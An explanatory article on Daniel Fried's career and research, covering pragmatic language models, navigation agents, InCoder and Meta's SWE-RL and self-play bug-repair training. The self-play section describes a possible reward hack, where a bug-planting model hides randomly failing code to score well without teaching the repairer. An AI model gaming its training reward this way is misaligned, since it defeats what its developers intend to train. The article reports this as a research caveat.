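# Daniel Fried: his career and research from Berkeley to Meta and Carnegie Mellon

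## What has Daniel Fried's career been, and who are his main collaborators?

Daniel Fried is a computer scientist and assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute. He works on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and especially on how people can use ordinary language to tell computers what to do. He received his doctorate from UC Berkeley in 2021 and joined Carnegie Mellon in 2022. He has also held two appointments at Meta, one of them alongside his professorship.

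Most of the systems he now studies start from a language model, a neural network that is trained to predict text and can then write prose or code and follow instructions. Language grounding connects words to things outside text, such as images, web pages or actions. An agent uses a language model to take a series of actions, observing the result of each. Researchers compare such systems on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

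Throughout his work, Fried has tried to make computers better at communicating with people. In his 2024 *Statement of Career Goals*, he wrote that current systems are often ambiguous or too wordy, fail to adjust to what their users know, and make assumptions when they should ask questions. He thinks this affects whether people use them at all, since users could do the job by hand instead. He usually addresses these problems by giving the system a model of its human partner, which it can use to estimate what the person wants and how they are likely to interpret what it writes. This approach draws on pragmatics, the study of how context, goals and expectations about a partner shape what an utterance conveys. On his homepage, Fried calls pragmatics a recurring theme of his research.

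### Education

Fried studied at the University of Arizona from 2010 to 2014 and earned a bachelor's degree in computer science, mathematics and information science. Mihai Surdeanu advised his undergraduate thesis on predicting the traits of communities from how people write about food on social media. In his curriculum vitae, Fried (2024) also lists two research internships abroad in 2013. At the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan, he worked with Kevin Duh on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system. At RWTH Aachen University in Germany, he used machine learning to help convert ordinary programs into ones that run in parallel. He did not work on code again for about eight years.

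Fried spent 2014–15 at Cambridge on a Churchill Scholarship and wrote an M.Phil. thesis under Stephen Clark on a way of computing the meaning of a sentence from numerical representations of its words. This approach represents a transitive verb as a three-dimensional array of numbers (a tensor), because the verb has to combine with both a subject and an object. Such arrays are large and hard to learn, so Fried worked on approximating them with far fewer numbers. The Cambridge Computer Laboratory gave him its prize for the best M.Phil. student of 2015.

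He was then a doctoral student of Dan Klein at Berkeley from 2015 to 2021. His first papers there were on parsing, the recovery of a sentence's grammatical structure. From 2018 he also published on instructions and pragmatics, work that led to his thesis, *Learning Grounded Pragmatic Communication*. He taught Berkeley's undergraduate course in artificial intelligence in the summer of 2018. Fellowships from Huawei, Tencent and Google helped support him between 2017 and 2021.

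Fried did two industry internships during his doctorate. In 2016 he worked on personalized medicine at Microsoft Research. In the summer of 2019 he worked on a topic closer to his main interests at Google DeepMind, building models that use language to divide a video into the separate actions it shows. His hosts there were Aida Nematzadeh, Chris Dyer and Stephen Clark, his former adviser at Cambridge. All three co-wrote the resulting 2020 paper with him, and Nematzadeh later wrote a survey of pragmatics with him.

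### The two appointments at Meta

Fried spent 2021–22, the year after his doctorate, at the University of Washington and Facebook AI Research (FAIR), now Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. His CV lists a postdoc at Washington, hosted by Luke Zettlemoyer, and a separate position as a visiting researcher at FAIR, hosted by Mike Lewis. His homepage combines the two as a postdoc at "FAIR Seattle and the University of Washington". Zettlemoyer has posts at both institutions, as a professor at Washington and a senior research director at Meta. Both hosts were among Fried's co-authors on InCoder, a model that can fill in a missing stretch of code.

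It is less clear whether Fried still holds his later position as a research scientist at Meta. He writes on his homepage that he is "also a research scientist at Meta", but the page is undated and still lists students from fall 2023, so it is weak evidence about the present. The biography for *Doing More with Less*, a seminar at Stanford in May 2026, lists him as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon and mentions Meta only as a place where he was a postdoc.

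Fried most likely started at Meta between April 2024 and February 2025. His CV from April 16, 2024 doesn't list the post. The earliest sign of it is in a paper dated February 26, 2025, *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), which lists him under both Carnegie Mellon and GenAI, which was Meta's generative AI group. The paper uses reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding the outputs that score well) to improve a language model at repairing software. In July 2025 he gave a keynote in Vienna, and *The 1st Workshop for Research on Agent Language Models* (Kamalloo, Gontier and colleagues, 2025) includes a biography with the same wording about Meta as his homepage.

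By the end of 2025 he seems to have moved within Meta. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up first posted in December 2025, lists him under FAIR and Carnegie Mellon. The published version came out at a conference in 2026, but authors commonly list the institution where they did the work even if they have since left, so it doesn't show whether he is still at Meta. The Stanford biography, only a few sentences long, doesn't show this either. Carnegie Mellon's October 2026 news report on him, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026), doesn't mention Meta, though a university has little reason to mention a professor's other employer. On this evidence he held the Meta post through most of 2025, and his present status there is unknown.

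This has some bearing on how to read his recent papers on code. In the self-play paper, Wei and colleagues disclose that several of them work at Meta and that Meta developed the model they trained and used for comparison.

### Students and partners at Carnegie Mellon

Fried joined Carnegie Mellon in the fall of 2022, according to his profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks. His group is called Language Agents, Reasoning and Communication. In the career statement, Fried says he continued to work on grounding and interactive communication, the subjects of his doctorate, but that code generation was the larger area of growth. Much of this work has come from two partnerships, each centered on a doctoral student he and a colleague advised together.

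Jing Yu Koh's other adviser was Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a machine learning researcher. Fried's publication list includes five papers with Koh and Salakhutdinov, the earlier ones about images and the later ones about agents. The first two, both from 2023, introduced FROMAGe and GILL, systems that let a language model take part in a conversation containing images. FROMAGe retrieves existing images that suit the conversation, and GILL can also generate new ones.

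Both systems join models that other people had already trained. A language model and an image model each turn their input into embeddings, but they learn these separately, so the numbers that stand for a dog in one have no meaning in the other. Training a new model on text and images together would be expensive. Koh, Fried and Salakhutdinov instead left the existing models unchanged and trained only translation layers between them. One layer converts an image's embedding into a form that the language model can take in alongside words. Another converts the language model's output into a form that can drive an image search or an image generator. Fried reports that this took relatively little data and computing power, and that the combined systems kept many of the abilities the language model had learned from text alone, such as holding a dialogue or picking up a task from examples in the prompt.

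The three then worked on web agents, which carry out tasks by operating websites. VisualWebArena, with Koh as first author, is a benchmark of web tasks that require an agent to interpret images. Later papers covered planning by search and adversarial robustness, meaning how well a system keeps to its task when someone alters its inputs to mislead it. Aditi Raghunathan and her student Chen Henry Wu joined them for the robustness work.

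Zora Zhiruo Wang's other adviser was Graham Neubig, who works on natural language processing and agents. This has been the more prolific of the two partnerships. Fried lists a dozen papers with Wang, ten of them also with Neubig. The first, in 2023, were about ways to test whether generated code runs and gives the right answer. Later papers were about tools, meaning functions that a language model can call. In TroVE, a method from 2024, the model writes its own reusable functions as it works through a set of problems. Wang, Neubig and Fried later applied the idea to web agents, which was the subject of Fried's Vienna keynote. In the keynote's abstract, published in the proceedings edited by Kamalloo and colleagues, he adds that people find it easier to check what an agent did when it used such functions.

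Wang, Fried and Neubig wrote their two latest papers together with Diyi Yang. One compares how AI agents and people do the same jobs in a range of occupations. In the other, a 2026 position paper, they argue that research on coding agents has left humans out. This returns to a concern Fried raised in 2024, that a system can be good at producing code and still be a poor collaborator.

Neubig was also the senior author of WebArena, the benchmark of web tasks that VisualWebArena extended. Fried was one of WebArena's eleven authors and sat on the doctoral committees of its two lead authors, Shuyan Zhou and Frank Xu. He had a larger part in VisualWebArena, since he is its last-named author, a position that usually goes to a senior supervisor.

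As of April 2024, Fried had two more doctoral advisees. Saujas Vaduguru, whom he advised alone, has stayed closest to the themes of Fried's Berkeley thesis. Their joint papers apply pragmatic reasoning to writing programs from examples, to computer-aided design, and to the shorthand that partners develop over repeated conversations. Yewen Pu worked with them on several of these papers. Andy Liu, whom Fried co-advised with Mona Diab, studies social behavior in language models, including negotiation and how models prioritize conflicting values. Fried also advised a master's student, Alex Xie, with Matt Gormley and Vincent Hellendoorn.

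Fried also has regular co-authors who do not appear among his advisees. Yiqing Xie has written five papers with Fried and Carolyn Rose, four of them about code. Sida Wang of Meta has co-written six papers with Fried, from Fried's postdoctoral year through the self-play paper, which makes him the most consistent collaborator across Fried's two periods at the company.

### Teaching, advisory work and funding

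In the spring of 2024, Fried taught a course on his newer subject, Neural Code Generation, which he had developed with his colleague Sean Welleck. He has also taught Carnegie Mellon's advanced course in natural language processing and two courses on multimodal machine learning, which combines text, images and other kinds of data. Outside his department, he helped organize a 2024 workshop on language models for agents and was ethics chair that year for NAACL, one of the main conferences in his field.

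His research on code led to two outside roles. In the career statement, Fried mentions consulting for GitHub, the company behind the programming assistant Copilot, and advising BigCode, an open research collaboration that has released the code models SantaCoder and StarCoder. He is also an author of the BigCode papers, but the StarCoder paper has 68 authors, so his being listed is evidence of little more than that he took part.

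Fried won the Okawa Research Award in 2023. By the time of the Stanford seminar, he had also received a Microsoft Faculty Fellowship and a CAREER Award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty. On his homepage, he thanks the Okawa Foundation, Google, Cisco Systems, Autodesk and Open Philanthropy for gifts. Of these donors, Open Philanthropy is the one with a particular interest in AI safety, and it has long funded research on risks from advanced AI. Fried does not say how much each donor gave or which projects the gifts supported.

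In October 2026 he became an AI2050 Early Career Fellow. Kohlhaas reports that the program, run by the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, will give that year's 28 fellows up to $16 million over three years. Akari Asai, a colleague in the same institute who had worked with Fried and Zora Wang on a code benchmark, was also a fellow that year. Zettlemoyer had received the senior version of the fellowship a year earlier. Fried's project is on trustworthy communication within teams of AI agents. He plans to develop methods for agents to verify one another's commitments and base their messages on explicit plans, in a form that people can follow.

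## What did his Berkeley research show about using language in context?

In his doctoral research at Berkeley, Fried found that computers write much clearer instructions when they predict how a reader will interpret them. They also follow instructions somewhat better when they account for why a person chose those words. His thesis, *Learning Grounded Pragmatic Communication* (Fried, 2021), applies this approach to written directions, navigation inside buildings and dialogue. It builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's view of conversation as cooperative, with speakers and listeners each trying to work out what the other is thinking.

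Much of pragmatics concerns what a speaker could have said but did not. In *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022) give the example "some of the apples are red", which usually conveys that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said "all".

### Rational Speech Acts

In 2012, the cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced Rational Speech Acts (RSA), a family of models that expresses this kind of reasoning as probabilities. In the slides for his talk *Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Grounded Instructions*, Fried contrasts "Go to the chair" with "Go to that piece of furniture".

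Suppose a room holds a chair and a table. The word "chair" fits only the chair, "furniture" fits both, and the table has no word of its own. RSA starts with a literal listener, L0, who considers only whether a word fits an object:

L0(object | word) ∝ fit(word, object) × P(object)

Fit is 1 or 0, and P(object) is the prior, the probability of the object before anyone speaks. ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the results by their total makes them add up to 1. With equal priors, L0 gives the chair and the table a probability of 1/2 each when the word is "furniture", and gives the chair a probability of 1 when the word is "chair".

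The speaker, S1, prefers words that would lead L0 to the right object:

S1(word | object) ∝ L0(object | word)

For a speaker who means the chair, "chair" scores 1 and "furniture" scores 1/2. Dividing each score by the total, 3/2, gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. A speaker who means the table can only use "furniture", so its probability is 1. Fuller versions of the model also give each word a penalty or a prior probability.

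The pragmatic listener, L1, then uses Bayes' rule to reason back from the word to the object:

L1(object | word) ∝ S1(word | object) × P(object)

On hearing "furniture", L1 gives the table a score of 1 × 1/2 and the chair a score of 1/3 × 1/2, so the table's share of the total is 3/4. "Furniture" fits both objects equally well, but the table scores higher because the speaker didn't use the better word available for the chair.

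Applying the model in this form requires someone to write down what each word can describe and list every alternative the speaker could have used. This is easy with two objects and two words, but impossible with routes through a building or instructions several sentences long.

### Learned speakers and listeners

In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, published in 2018, Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017) replaced the hand-written meanings with two neural networks trained on instructions that people had written. One, the base listener, takes an instruction and assigns probabilities to sequences of actions. The other, the base speaker, takes a sequence of actions and assigns probabilities to instructions.

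To write an instruction, the system has the base speaker propose 20 candidates. The base listener then estimates how likely each one is to produce the intended actions, and the system chooses the candidate with the highest value of

P_listener(actions | instruction)^λ × P_speaker(instruction | actions)^(1−λ)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The listener's score favors instructions that are easy to interpret correctly, while the speaker's score keeps them fluent. To follow an instruction, the networks swap roles. The listener proposes 40 sequences of actions, and the speaker scores how likely a person would be to describe each one with that instruction.

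This system follows textbook RSA only loosely. It can only choose from its shortlist, so it can't find a good answer that neither network proposed. Its pragmatic listener also reasons about a speaker learned from human data, whereas the textbook L1 reasons about a speaker derived from L0. People choose their words with listeners in mind, so the training data already reflects some pragmatics.

One test instruction was "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". The base listener took a long path that passed two objects and ended at a sofa. The pragmatic listener stopped earlier, because a person describing the longer path would probably have mentioned the sofa.

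The researchers used four simulated settings. One, called SAIL, is a set of virtual hallways. In the other three, the instructions concern beakers of chemicals (Alchemy), colored figures (Scene) or geometric shapes (Tangrams). For each setting, the researchers took 50 sequences of actions and asked three online workers to follow the directions for each sequence. The table shows the percentage of attempts that reached the right result.

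| Setting | Base speaker | Pragmatic speaker | Human-written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 62.8 | 75.2 | 73.2 |
| Alchemy | 29.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |
| Scene | 31.3 | 69.3 | 78.0 |
| Tangrams | 60.0 | 88.0 | 66.0 |

Instruction following improved less, by 3 to 11 percentage points in the hallways, about 2 in Alchemy and Scene, and not at all in Tangrams. Using more networks doesn't explain the gains. When Fried and colleagues compared ten speakers with a mixed group of ten speakers and listeners, the speakers alone scored 30.7% on Alchemy and the mixed group scored 74.7%.

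A system trained on human instructions can write better ones than people do. Fried explains this with a toy example, adapted here to cups, in the slides for a talk with the same title as his thesis. Three people describe a tall cup, two as "cup" and one as "tall cup". Three others describe a short cup, two as "cup" and one as "short cup". A speaker network that imitates them will write "cup" two times out of three. A listener network trained on the same six descriptions will assign "cup" equal odds of meaning either one, but will match "tall cup" only to the tall one. Choosing the description of the tall cup by the listener's score therefore produces "tall cup", which only one of the three people wrote.

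### Finding a way through unfamiliar buildings

Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018) next used photographs of real interiors in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*. They worked with Room-to-Room, a benchmark in which an agent receives written directions and moves between fixed viewpoints in a scanned building. It has 7,189 routes, about ten meters long on average, each with three descriptions written by people. The agent succeeds if it stops within three meters of the goal.

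With so few routes to learn from, agents did badly in buildings they had not seen. Fried and colleagues used a speaker network in two ways to help the listener, which they called the follower. Before training the follower, they sampled 178,000 more routes through the training buildings and used the speaker to generate directions for each. The follower trained first on these synthetic directions, then on the human ones, which were less noisy.

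The speaker also helped choose routes during navigation. The follower searched for up to 40 candidate routes, and the speaker scored how well each one explained the directions. The best weight on the speaker's scores, λ, was 0.95, so the choice depended almost entirely on them. In one case, the directions told the agent to walk into a bedroom and turn left at a table clock, but there were two bedrooms. The follower alone went into the one without a clock, and adding the speaker's scores led it to the other.

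A third change, unrelated to pragmatics, gave the agent a panoramic view and let it choose directly which neighboring viewpoint to move to. Earlier agents saw only what was in front of them and turned in small steps.

The system succeeded 53.5% of the time in test buildings it had not seen before, compared with 25.3% for the best earlier system and 86.4% for people. These scores are from 2018 and are a poor guide to what current systems can do, but the experiments on separate components are still informative. The table shows success rates on the validation routes, which the researchers used during development.

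| Version | Familiar buildings (%) | Unfamiliar buildings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic follower | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| Complete system | 70.1 | 54.6 |
| Without synthetic directions | 63.3 | 49.5 |
| Without panoramic view and movement | 57.2 | 39.3 |
| Without speaker scores, but with route search | 68.4 | 43.7 |
| Without speaker scores or route search | 66.4 | 35.5 |

Removing both the route search and the speaker's scores lowered performance by 19 points in unfamiliar buildings. Search alone recovered about 8 of those points, so the speaker's scores account for the other 11. In familiar buildings, where the follower was already fairly good, the speaker's scores added less than 2 points.

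The agent also has to move around to see the routes before it can compare them. A public competition required entrants to count all their movement, including backtracking, and by that measure the agent walked an average of 1,257 meters per instruction. That would hardly be acceptable for a robot in someone's house, though it might be in a simulation.

Dou and Peng (2022) developed the method further in *FOAM*. The original speaker learned to imitate human directions, whether or not its directions were useful for training a follower. *FOAM* kept updating the speaker based on how well the follower performed, and it improved on strong comparison systems.

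The last part of the thesis is about conversation. In *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue*, Fried, Chiu and Klein (2021) built a system for a game in which two players see overlapping parts of a field of dots and have to agree on one they share. Before speaking, the system uses a listener model to check whether its partner could pick out the dots it is about to describe. According to Fried's slides, it succeeded in 47% of games with people, compared with 30% for an earlier system. Pragmatics probably accounted for only a small part of the improvement. When the systems played against copies of themselves, a better model for understanding the partner's descriptions raised success from 42% to 59%, and adding pragmatic word choice raised it only to 62%.

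### Partner models as a source of training data

At Carnegie Mellon, Fried and his co-authors began training systems with simulated partners, so that the finished systems would not have to simulate anyone while in use. They did this first in program synthesis, where a computer writes a program from examples of what it should do.

The problem has the same structure as the furniture example, with programs in place of objects and examples in place of words. Suppose a user wants a pattern that matches a 4 followed by at least two As, and gives a 4 with a long row of As as an example. A pattern with one or more As would also match, but a user who meant that would probably have shown "4A". A computer can check exactly whether a program fits an example, so nobody has to write the meanings down, but there are still far too many programs and examples to compare them all.

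In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023), Vaduguru, Fried and Pu got around this by sampling. For each target program, a speaker network proposes examples and a listener network proposes rival programs. The method applies the RSA formulas to this small set and keeps the example that best singles out the target. Both networks then train on the chosen examples, and the cycle repeats.

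Eleven people tested the system by describing text patterns with up to ten examples each. It found the right pattern 66.1% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a version trained on randomly chosen examples. A version trained on human-written examples for 400 patterns reached 58.7%, and the gap is small enough that it may be as good as the new system. The new method used human-written examples for only 40 patterns, to decide which version of the model to keep.

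In *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) used a simpler shortcut. They ran the slow, exact RSA calculation in advance and condensed its results into a single ranking of all programs. A fast ordinary synthesizer can then find the programs that fit the user's examples and pick the one ranked highest. This method was orders of magnitude faster than exact RSA, and more accurate with people than a synthesizer without pragmatics. The researchers also proved that the ranking gives the same answer as RSA when the user provides only one example.

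In his thesis talk, Fried named adapting to a partner as future work. People who talk to each other repeatedly develop conventions, or shared shorthand. For example, a speaker giving directions might say "the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" the first time and "the patio" the next. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained models to form conventions using a game with four images. A speaker describes one image, a listener guesses which it is, and each image comes up five times.

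The researchers had two models play each other. Each turn, the speaker model produced four descriptions and the listener model guessed from each. Training then favored the shortest description that led to a correct guess over any that were longer or failed. The training used no human conversations and did not directly reward the speaker for being briefer than in earlier rounds.

When the trained speaker played with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over a game, while success rose by about 15%. For tangrams, abstract shapes with no obvious names, descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this speaker than to the comparison models. A speaker rewarded only for success gave accurate descriptions, but they grew 7% longer over the game. When the researchers rewarded only brevity, in a test with a simulated listener, accuracy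 fell nearly to chance.

### Do strong language models still need partner models?

In their 2023 survey, Fried and colleagues called this question unresolved. They argued that language models learn from text with little direct access to the situations in which people use it or to its effects. They wanted researchers to test systems in longer conversations where each partner sees something different, and to measure effort as well as success. They expected explicit partner models to be most useful where data is scarce, as when a system must adapt to one person.

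The convention study gives some support to the view that ordinary training isn't enough. An instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3, a Google language model that also accepts images, described photographs successfully, but its descriptions stayed long and it kept rewording them. Vaduguru and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi, which found that even highly capable models of the time did not become more efficient without heavy-handed prompting. Models have improved a lot since then, so this may no longer be true of the best ones.

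The same study is also evidence against simulating a partner during use. Its speaker had no separate listener model and adapted to people just by reading the history of the game. It needed simulated partners only for training. Whether training this way is enough seems to depend on the task. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu found that it worked for programs, but they cite a 2016 study of image captions by Jacob Andreas and Klein in which explicit reasoning during use did better. The navigation results also suggest that a partner model adds less when the underlying system is already good at the task.

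Partner models are more promising for deciding what to ask. In his 2024 career statement, Fried describes dialogue systems that keep a probability for each thing the user might mean. A partner model predicts how the user would answer various questions, and the system asks the one most likely to reduce its uncertainty. He reports that this made conversations with people more accurate and efficient, and he expected explicit partner models to remain useful for systems that adapt to people over time.

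## What did he do at Meta, and how did code become a main subject?

Fried began working on code generation as a postdoc at Meta in 2021–22. In his career statement, he wrote that millions of developers were using tools such as GitHub's Copilot, but that these fell far short of writing software with another person. Two programmers can ask each other questions, point at the screen and write test cases for each other. The tools mostly offered sophisticated auto-complete, and he thought they communicated so poorly that they made some programmers' code worse. He planned to use software development as a main setting for his research on grounding and partner models.

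### InCoder

Most code models in 2022 generated code from left to right, using only the text that came before. But programmers often fix a bug, add a comment or rename a variable in the middle of a file, where the code after the change matters as much as the code before it.

Fried, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2022), in *InCoder*, taught a model infilling, which means generating a missing stretch of code from the text on both sides. They did this by rearranging the training files. They cut out a random stretch, left a marker in its place and moved the stretch to the end of the file. Take this three-line function:

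```
def area(width, height):
    result = width * height
    return result
```

With the second line cut out, the training text looks like this:

```
def area(width, height):
    (blank 1)
    return result
(blank 1)
    result = width * height
(end of blank 1)
```

The model still works from left to right, but it has already processed `return result` when it reaches the missing line, so it can infer that the line has to give `result` a value. A model given only the first line might have called the variable `a`, and the function would have crashed. To edit a real file, a user puts a marker where the new code should go, and the model writes that code at the end.

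The main model had 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Its training data consisted of 159 gigabytes of openly licensed code and 57 gigabytes of text from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

To measure how much the code after the gap helped, Fried and colleagues used the same model in three ways. In the first, it wrote from left to right and ignored that code. In the second, it wrote several candidates from left to right, then chose the one that best fit the code on both sides. In the third, it used infilling.

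| Task | Left to right | Left to right, then choose | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing line (% that pass tests) | 48.2 | 54.9 | 69.0 |
| One or more missing lines (% that pass tests) | 24.9 | 28.2 | 38.6 |
| Return type (% correct) | 12.0 | 12.4 | 58.1 |
| Variable name (% correct) | 18.4 | 23.5 | 30.6 |

The largest gain was on return types, the labels at the top of Python functions that give the kind of value each function produces. The evidence for the label is in the code below it, so a model writing left to right has to predict the label without that code. The gain was much smaller for docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers put inside functions. On a measure of overlap with human-written descriptions, infilling scored 18.3 and left-to-right writing scored 16.1. Systems trained on about 250,000 examples of the task scored between 18.1 and 20.4.

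Learning to infill did not make the model worse at ordinary code generation. Among smaller models with the same training data, the one that learned infilling solved 8% of the problems in a standard Python benchmark, compared with 6% for the one that didn't. OpenAI developed a similar method at about the same time and also found no loss.

Fried describes the InCoder models as the first open-source models that could fill in arbitrary regions of code, and he reported about 200,000 downloads by 2024. The BigCode collaboration later used a similar approach in SantaCoder and StarCoder. According to the survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), SantaCoder, with only 1.1 billion parameters, beat InCoder at both generation and infilling.

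### Other postdoctoral work

A code model can write many different programs for the same request, but the user usually wants one. In *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022) took 25 programs from Codex, OpenAI's code model, ran each on a test input and picked the program whose output agreed with the most others. If five programs return 6, 6, 6, 9 and an error, the method picks one of the three that returned 6, without anyone having to supply the right answer.

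On a benchmark of database queries, this method was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% when Codex wrote a single program by always choosing the most likely next word. The method relies on correct programs behaving the same even when they look different. It will fail if most of the candidates share a mistake.

Fried also worked on Cicero, a FAIR system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. One part of Cicero predicted what the other players would do and planned its moves. A language model then wrote messages that fit the plan. *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy*, published in *Science* in 2022, reports that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and scored more than twice the human average. The project is clearly related to Fried's thesis, since Cicero had to predict how partners would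 respond to it. However, he was one of a large team, so the result shows little about his own contribution.

### SWE-RL

In his second period at Meta, Fried worked on systems that fix bugs in whole software projects. The usual benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from GitHub, where developers share code and discuss changes to it. A system solves a problem if its change to the code passes the project's tests.

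Other researchers had already used reinforcement learning on programming-contest problems, where a computer can run each answer and reward the correct ones. This is harder with real software because each project needs its own installed packages and working tests. In *SWE-RL*, Wei and colleagues instead rewarded the model for writing a change that resembled the one a human developer had made, so they didn't have to run the code during training.

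They gathered GitHub's public record from January 2015 to August 2024 and copied 4.6 million projects. From these they assembled 24 million accepted pull requests, which are proposed changes with the discussion around them. They filtered out automated and unsuitable ones, leaving about 11 million. They also excluded every project in SWE-bench so that the model could not train on the projects used to test it.

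For reinforcement learning, they selected pull requests that fixed a reported bug. The model received the bug report, the full text of the files the developer had changed, and some related files that needed no change. Earlier versions, trained without the related files, had learned to edit every file they were given.

The reward for each attempt was:

- −1 if the model wrote its change in the wrong format
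- otherwise, the similarity between its change and the developer's, from 0 to 1

The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training compared them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Partial credit was important because two people rarely write a fix exactly the same way. When the researchers rewarded only exact matches, the average reward therefore stayed near zero.

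The finished model, based on Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. This was the best reported result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters, though Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 53.0%. For each problem, the model wrote 500 possible fixes, and the system used tests to choose one to submit. With only 20 per problem, the score was 33.6%.

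In a simpler comparison, the researchers gave each model the right files and allowed it one fix. The original Llama solved 5.4% of the problems, a version trained to imitate worked examples solved 29.6%, and the *SWE-RL* model solved 34.8%. The original Llama followed the required format only 12.2% of the time, so much of the *SWE-RL* model's gain over it came from learning the format. The five-point lead over the imitation-trained model is better evidence that the reward improved the repairs themselves.

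Wei and colleagues also reported gains on tasks that the model had not trained on. The results were uneven:

| Task | Original Llama | After SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's input | 60.5 | 71.6 |
| Predicting a program's output | 61.9 | 75.5 |
| Using code libraries (two versions of the test) | 28.4 and 29.1 | 28.4 and 29.1 |
| Mathematics, strict format | 63.2 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient format | 70.9 | 73.7 |
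| General knowledge and language | 86.5 | 86.8 |

The model clearly got better at reasoning about code. Most of its apparent gain in mathematics came from putting answers in the right format, and the gain in general knowledge was tiny. The paper's summary lists library use among the improvements, but those scores did not change.

The researchers acknowledge that their reward is based on comparing text, not on what the code does, so a correct fix could receive a low reward if it differed from the developer's. Their system also followed a fixed series of steps and could not learn by exploring a project. They addressed both problems in the follow-up.

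### Self-play

*SWE-RL* depended on bug reports and fixes that people had written. In the self-play paper, first posted in December 2025, Wei and colleagues had a model create its own exercises by planting bugs and then repairing them. They took the idea from systems such as AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. The training loop works like this:

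1. The model receives a software project that is ready to run, but no bug reports or instructions for testing it. It explores the project and works out how to run the tests.
2. It plants a bug by removing code or undoing an old change from the project's history. It then deletes or weakens some of the tests that would catch the bug.
3. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed before the bug and that some fail after it. They also confirm that every changed file contributes to the bug.
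4. The same model, with a different prompt, receives the damaged project and the missing tests. It typically makes eight separate attempts at a repair.
5. Failed repairs become new bugs for it to fix, since they resemble the mistakes that developers make by accident.

Training updates the model on both jobs. A repair earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 if they don't. The reward for planting a bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

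- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The planter therefore gets a reward of 0.775 for a bug that the model repairs once in eight attempts, and 0.1 for one that it repairs four times. But extremely hard bugs are risky. If the model has a 5% chance of repairing a bug on each attempt, all eight attempts will fail about two times in three, and the planter will get the penalty. Wei and colleagues calculate that the best target is a success rate of around 20%.

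They started from an early version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter Meta model whose listed authors do not include Fried. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The self-play model also stayed ahead of a version trained on human-written bug reports and tests. The researchers estimate the noise in the SWE-bench Verified results at about 2 points, well below the gain over the starting model. The benchmark problems are described in English, unlike the self-play exercises, so the skill carried over to a different kind of request.

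Planting bugs without practicing repairs made the model worse. Practicing on a fixed set of bugs from earlier runs helped less than continuing to create new ones. When the researchers simply asked for bugs, the model made trivial changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1. Rewarding bugs based on their difficulty worked only slightly better than rewarding every valid bug equally.

Wei and colleagues call their method a first step, although the paper's title refers to "superintelligent software agents", and they explain why more self-play could stop working. In chess, a player can win only by playing better, but a clever bug planter could earn its best reward without teaching the repairer anything. For example, it could add code that fails at random four times out of five and hide it too well for the repairer to find. It could also keep making one kind of problem harder and ignore all the others.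 The researchers recommend limiting self-play and basing it on a wide range of real software.

They also doubt that prolonged self-play would help a model communicate with people, since two copies of it could drift into a private language. They cite the Cicero team's argument that self-play without human data may not produce a good partner for humans. In the Ultimatum game, for instance, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they find unfair.

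### Training for a wider range of tasks

At Carnegie Mellon, Fried's group has looked for cheaper training tasks that teach coding agents more general skills. *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that more than 70% of requests to these agents involve something other than fixing a reported problem. Training only on such fixes can weaken other skills. One existing training set raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6% but lowered its test-writing score from 9.0% to 2.8%.

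Xie and colleagues, with Fried as last author, created four simpler kinds of exercise. The agent has to find a function from a description, find the code responsible for a bug, find everything a function calls, or rewrite a function whose contents have been removed. None of these requires a fully installed project, so each exercise cost an average of 0.07 cents to prepare.

The researchers collected 4,470 successful attempts by stronger models and trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate them. Its score rose to 32.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 16.9% on test writing, although it had not been trained on either task. A model trained directly on bug repair scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, at 40.2%.

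Training the model to search through a project and edit its files helped it work on real projects, while short, self-contained programming puzzles helped little. Training on the same projects used in the test gave no extra benefit, which suggests that the model learned general habits rather than facts about particular software.

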